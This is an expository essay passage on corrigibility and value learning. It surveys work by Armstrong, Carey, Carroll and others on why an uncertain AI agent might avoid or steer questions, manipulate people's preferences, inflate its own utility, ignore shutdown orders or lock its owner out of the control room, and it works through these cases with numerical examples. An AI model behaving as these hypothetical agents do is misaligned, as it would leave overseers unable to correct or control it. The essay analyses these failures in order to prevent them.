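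A subtler version of the problem remains after the correction. The agent now judges its later acts by its later credences, but it has worked out that the programmer will say "cake". If it asks, it will make one cake and score 1. If it doesn't ask, its credences stay at 50-50 and it causes three deaths, for an expected score of 1.5. So it avoids the question. If it could make three cakes but cause only one death, it would be so eager to ask that it would give up some utility to get the answer.

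If an agent treated the programmer's answer as evidence about an existing fact, it would already believe in cake once it knew what the programmer was going to say. The faulty agent changes its credence only when it hears the answer. The same distinction applies to the goal in the sealed envelope. An agent that must pursue the goal already written on the sheet gains nothing by forging it. But if its goal is whatever it reads when it opens the envelope, it has a reason to swap in a sheet with an easier goal.

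Armstrong lists some ways an agent could steer a person's answer, such as choosing whom to ask, waiting until they are tired, or using leading questions. In trolley problems, people respond differently to pulling a lever than to pushing someone, so an agent that generalises from simple examples could pick the example that gives the values it prefers. At the extreme, it could take over the communication channel and answer its own questions.

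### A condition that removes the incentive

To stop this, Armstrong requires that no action can change the agent's expected credence in any candidate:

E[P(u is right), after action a] = P(u is right) now

He calls this *conservation of expected ethics*. This still lets the agent learn a lot. Asking may move its credence in cake from 0.5 to 0 or 1, as long as it considers the two outcomes equally likely. The condition rules out the subtler case, where asking was certain to move the credence to 1.

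It isn't quite enough, though. Suppose the agent can make either three of one thing or one of the other, and will find out which is easier before it acts. It plans to make the easy one, for an expected score of 1.5. It then learns that a reliable person is about to say "the right goal is the hard one". If it listens, it will make only one item and score 1, so it would rather not hear. Yet listening leaves its expected credence that cake is the right goal at 0.5, because cake is as likely to be hard as easy.

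The condition therefore has to hold given any fact h:

E[P(u is right | h), after action a] = P(u is right | h) now

If death is the easy option, the agent knows that listening would leave it with no credence in death. The stronger condition requires its credence in death, given that death is easy, to be zero already, so it gains nothing by refusing to listen.

An agent that satisfies this condition, and judges its later acts by its later credences, has no reason to avoid or bias an answer. It asks only when the answer would improve its decisions. Armstrong says he doesn't know how to build such an agent, and that the condition may be too strong to be useful. Giving the agent a separate preference for learning would violate the condition again, because the agent might then avoid anyone likely to contradict what it had learned.

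His alternative is to compensate the agent for each change of goal. When its utility function changes from u to v, the agent receives

v − E(v, if the change happens) + E(u, if it doesn't)

The agent then gains nothing by causing or preventing the change. But it also has no incentive to preserve what it will need afterwards. If the owner is going to switch a paperclip agent to making staples at noon, it will scrap all the staple wire at 11:59 to make one more paperclip. It may also neglect the equipment that lets her switch it.

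### People whose preferences change

Conservation of expected ethics protects the agent's beliefs about the right function, but the agent may also be able to change what the human wants. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories. He hates the first exposure and scores it at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores each later one at +100. Ten exposures then total 800, compared with 0 for doing nothing, so a system that maximises Bob's total satisfaction over time will convert him. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time are trained towards much the same goal.

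Using only Bob's original preferences avoids this result if he starts out hating conspiracy theories. But if he already believes them, the system will keep showing them to him, even if he would otherwise have lost interest. Similarly, a therapy chatbot that learns its user's preferences on the first day could keep encouraging unhealthy thoughts that the user would have come to question.

The mathematics doesn't determine which Bob to listen to. Suppose the exposures are piano lessons, which he hates at first and is later glad he took. The numbers could be identical, but many people would now favour the influence. Carroll and colleagues compare eight definitions of alignment for people whose preferences change, and each one either leads to influence that people may not want or is so cautious that the system often can do nothing. They remain mildly hopeful, because people manage to help friends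 whose wishes change without a theory of how to do it.

This affects deference as well as asking. A human who pursues only the right utility function is good to defer to, but after enough time with the agent she may be pursuing one the agent gave her. *Human Control* (2023) defines a *vigilant* human as one who asks for shutdown whenever letting the agent continue has negative expected utility. Even an agent that keeps her vigilant and always obeys a shutdown order can make itself indispensable, so that she never has a reason to give the order. It can also influence her mood, her preferences and her other instructions, as long as it does enough good that continuing still looks worthwhile.

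### Sweetening the new goal

Another proposal, from the philosopher Simon Goldstein, lets the agent take into account the utility functions it may later have. It builds on Richard Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), which advises people facing life-changing decisions to maximise a weighted average of their present and future utilities.

In Goldstein's example, an AI has made 500 paperclips, each worth one point to it, and can make 500 more. Its designers offer to change its goal to staples, worth ten points each, and it would then make 500 staples. An ordinary agent refuses, because refusing is worth 1,000 points by its present utility function and accepting is worth 500. An aggregating agent accepts, because it averages the 500 points that accepting is worth by its present function with the 5,000 it is worth by the future one, which gives 2,750.

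The AI accepts the offer because the designers *sweetened* the new goal with a higher score per item. If each staple scored one point, the average would be 500 and the AI would refuse, so the designers have to offer more than three points per staple. But an agent that responds to sweetening also has a reason to raise its own score, by rewriting its utility function to give ten points per paperclip or by manipulating people into doing so. This is the scaling problem again, because the agent treats bigger numbers as better outcomes. Scoring staples and paperclips equally would remove the incentive to inflate scores, but also the agent's reason to accept the correction.

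Goldstein suggests giving less weight to goals that offer more utility. For the AI to be indifferent between accepting and refusing a goal that offers ten points per staple, its present goal needs a weight of about 0.89, or about 0.99 at a hundred points per staple. He also suggests counting future utilities only for actions that take little effort, which would include accepting an offer but not a long campaign of manipulation. He concedes that an agent might still nudge people constantly in small, low-effort ways. One advantage is that the approach doesn't depend on uncertainty, so the agent has no special reason to keep watching people instead of letting them switch it off.

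### A plus sign in place of a minus

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines a robot that is uncertain about the wrong thing. The off-switch game is one of a family of games called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), in which a human and a robot share a utility function that only the human knows.

The robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and only the human knows which. The risky action is therefore worth either 2 or −50, so a robot with the correct formula has a strong reason to listen to her. But there is a 10% chance that the programmers typed a plus sign, in which case the robot believes the risky action is worth 2 + 52θ. It is still unsure about θ, but it thinks the risky action is worth either 2 or 54, so nothing she could tell it about θ would make the safe action look better.

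A faulty robot ignores an order to shut down for the same reason. There is a 5% chance that the robot is faulty and θ is 1, which contributes −2.5 to the expected score. Even if the human got the maximum of 2 in every other case, the expected score would be −0.6.

If the programmers instead hard-code the robot to obey a shutdown order, the human can tell it to take the safe action and switch it off if it takes the risky one. That scores 1 with a working robot and 0 with a faulty one, for an average of 0.9. The problem returns if the robot can avoid the place where the switch works. Carey considers rewarding the robot for shutting down, but then a working robot shuts down too, and the human gets nothing. A reward exactly equal to what the robot expects to lose by shutting down works if avoiding the switch leaves it slightly worse off, but fails if it can gain even slightly by doing so, for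 example by using the parts for something else.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' theorem about the off-switch game doesn't cover this robot, because it assumes that the robot's beliefs are correct. Carey argues that people need a shutdown button for cases where the designers have got something wrong. A hard-coded switch can have bugs too, but checking one small module is much easier than checking everything the robot believes about human values. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* takes a similar approach, making deference and access to the switch separate goals that take priority over the robot's task.

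An agent can also misread an order even if its formula has no bug. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* extends the off-switch game to 100 rounds and gives the robot two possible actions. It proposes the first, and the human tells it to shut off. The robot correctly concludes that the first action is bad, but it stays on to propose the second, which might be good. The post suggests letting the human say "wait" as well, so that "shut off" has to mean more than rejecting the proposed action. A commenter argues that the greater danger is a robot with the wrong model of the human or the wrong prior over her values, and that her mistakes are mostly harmless if the robot knows exactly what kind she makes.

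### Vanilla, chocolate and a list without chocolate

Suppose an agent is 99.99% sure that a man prefers vanilla ice cream to chocolate, and he asks for chocolate. If the agent assumes that he asks for the wrong flavour 10% of the time, each request multiplies the odds on chocolate by nine. After one request, the agent is still 99.9% sure that he prefers vanilla. After five independent requests, it is about 86% sure that he prefers chocolate, so a bad prior has only delayed the correction.

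If chocolate isn't on the agent's list, no number of requests for it will help, because the agent has to explain each one as a mistake about a flavour it does know. Requests also won't help if chocolate is on the list but the agent thinks the man is biased against admitting how much he likes vanilla, because they are then no evidence against vanilla.

Watching him for longer doesn't solve this. Benavoli and colleagues state a standard premise of this research, that the ultimate source of information about human preferences is human behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone isn't enough. They model a person as a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a *planner*, which turns those wants into actions and contains all the person's biases. The agent sees only the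 actions, and many different pairs of reward function and planner produce the same actions.

Suppose the factory owner makes staples in every situation the agent could observe. All of these explanations fit:

- She wants staples and always chooses the best action.
- She wants anything but staples and always chooses the worst action.
- She wants nothing, and making staples is a reflex.

Scientists usually deal with such ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair, and they show that this doesn't help. Given a program for her behaviour, a few extra lines produce any of the three explanations above. A realistic account, in which she wants staples but underestimates how long orders take and gets stubborn when tired, needs a longer program. And whatever the realistic account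 is, reversing both her wants and her planner gives another of almost the same length that fits equally well. (The result depends on the programming language, since one could invent a language in which the realistic account is the shortest. They argue that no reasonable language would do this.)

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that designers have to supply *normative assumptions* about what counts as a preference and what counts as an error. People seem to share many of these. If a chess player loses his queen and swears, most spectators will agree that he made a mistake and didn't want to lose it.

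This undermines deferring as well as asking. If the agent considers the first two explanations equally likely, and 60 boxes of staples are worth either +60 or −60, deferring to the owner has an expected value of zero. Asking her doesn't help, because her answer is more behaviour for the agent to interpret. The designers' assumptions about her errors determine whether the agent considers her worth deferring to.

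### An unlikely candidate that is easy to satisfy

In the cake example, death was the better choice at even credences only because deaths were easier to produce. The agent would prefer three deaths to one cake if its credence in the utility function that values deaths were above 25%. If it could cause ten deaths, a credence of just over 9% would be enough.

A candidate utility function that is easy to satisfy can also give the agent a reason to override the human. Suppose the factory agent is 95% sure that the owner wants staples, and it treats her ability to stop the machine as worth 40 boxes of staples. It assigns the other 5% to the possibility that she wants a high number on the stock-count screen. The agent could type one in a few seconds, but she would stop it unless it locked her out of the control room.

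Locking her out has an expected loss of 0.95 × 40 = 38 points. If each unit on the screen scores one point, adding 760 units offsets this loss (0.05 × 760 = 38), and typing a million takes little more work than typing a hundred. The agent therefore overrides her to satisfy a candidate it considers very unlikely, even though doing so requires almost no resources. If every candidate's score has a maximum of 100, the expected gain is at most 5 points, and the agent leaves her in control.

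Giving every candidate utility function the same maximum doesn't help if enough unlikely candidates favour the same action. Suppose the agent has 60% credence in staples and 1% in each of forty other goals, all of which it could fully achieve by locking the human out for a moment. Locking her out would now gain it up to 40 points and lose it 24.

### Does broad uncertainty tame over-optimisation?

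Armstrong has argued that a broad enough list can prevent the extreme results people fear from maximising a slightly wrong utility function. The agent should include everything its designers are unsure about, as well as what they know about the shape of human values, for example that returns diminish and that losing one important thing can ruin the rest. An agent that maximises the average with this information will spread its efforts, as the agent with 1,005 variables did.

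In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, Abram Demski doubts that this is enough. A mixture of utility functions may withstand more optimisation than a single slightly wrong function, but he sees no reason to expect it to withstand unlimited optimisation. He also thinks averaging gives the agent only a weak reason to hedge, because the agent will still accept a terrible outcome under one candidate function in exchange for moderate gains under many others.

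The right candidate is safe from this only if its credence is above one half. Suppose every candidate scores policies between 0 and 1, and the right one has credence 0.4. A policy that scores 0 under the right candidate and 1 under all the others averages 0.6, while a policy with the opposite scores averages 0.4. If the right candidate's credence were 0.6, the second policy would have the higher average. Demski notes that the worst case is unlikely, since plausible candidates tend to overlap, but he knows of no proof that they overlap enough.

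Armstrong made three replies in the comments on *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* First, he argues that the one-half rule assumes the right candidate's value is roughly proportional to resources. If that value instead falls steeply when some key variable is lost, the agent has a strong reason to protect that variable, and the losses will probably be limited. Second, he argues that the agent doesn't need to foresee every future problem, as long as it would recognise one when it arose. Third, he defines the right utility function as the output of a procedure for working out people's preferences, so a large enough list of candidates includes it by definition.

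The last reply is the most important here. Guarantees for this kind of learning usually require *realizability*, the assumption that one of the agent's hypotheses is true. Demski considers this unrealistic, because the agent is a small part of a much more complicated world, and people may have no exact utility function to include among the hypotheses. Without realizability, an agent's credences may never settle, however much evidence it gets. He wants methods that still work when every hypothesis is false. One that interests him is *quantilisation*, in which the agent picks at random from the best few per cent of ordinary plans instead of taking the single best plan it can find.

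The two agreed that the extra information helps, but neither was sure that it solves the whole problem. Armstrong later accepted in *bayesianism versus conservatism versus goodhart* that if the list leaves out a variable people need, an agent may sacrifice it completely for a small gain elsewhere and reduce the true utility to zero. He still prefers averaging to a cautious rule such as protecting the worst-served candidate. He argues that anyone with a good reason to expect the cautious rule to work could give that reason to the averaging agent as information.

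*AISC team report* adds the practical difficulty that the highest-scoring policies are usually unlike anything the designers have data about, so the agent has to rely on its prior most where nobody can check it.

### Four candidates and a missing one

To see how much these faults matter, suppose an agent has four candidate utility functions, with credences 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and a budget of 1. Each candidate has its own project, which scores the square root of the money spent on it. Money spent on the wrong project scores nothing. The human has half the agent's power and misidentifies the right function 10% of the time, both when she answers and when she acts. Asking her uses a tenth of the agent's budget.

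With square-root returns, the best compromise scores the square root of the sum of the squared credences. If the agent asks, it puts everything it has left into the project she names. (Hedging a little against her mistakes would add less than 0.01.)

| Policy | Calculation | Score if the right function is listed | Score if it isn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compromise | √(0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01) | 0.55 | 0 |
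| Defer | 0.9 × √0.5 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Ask, then act alone | 0.9 × √0.9 | 0.85 | 0 |

Asking is clearly best if the list is complete. Suppose there is a probability m that the right function isn't on the list and that only the human can pursue it. Asking scores 0.85 × (1 − m) on average, while deferring still scores 0.64, so deferring is better once m exceeds about 0.25.

Her error rate doesn't affect this limit, because it lowers both scores in the same proportion. Her power and the returns to spending matter a great deal.

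| Human's power compared with the agent's | Deferring wins when m exceeds (square-root returns) | Deferring wins when m exceeds (linear returns) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| 25% | 0.47 | 0.72 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| 80% | 0.06 | 0.11 |

Steering has a similar effect. If the agent persuades the human to name the most likely candidate regardless of what she wants, the policy scores only 0.4 × √0.9 = 0.38, which is worse than not asking. But an agent that treats her answer as certainly correct would calculate its score as 0.95. When the list of candidates is complete, asking scores lower than deferring if the agent steers her this way more than about 46% of the time.

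A designer can do these calculations, but an agent whose credences in the four candidates add up to 1 can't, because it believes m is zero. If m is actually 0.4, the agent will still ask and act alone, expecting 0.85 when the true average is 0.51.

The agent would do much better if it gave some credence to "none of these" and handed over control when the human gave that answer. Asking takes time, so she would then have only nine tenths of her usual budget and would score 0.9 × √0.45 = 0.60 when the right function was unlisted. Deferring from the start would be better only if m were above about 0.87. If the agent gave "none of these" no credence, it would attribute her answer to the 10% of cases in which it expects her to be wrong, and would fund one of its own four projects.
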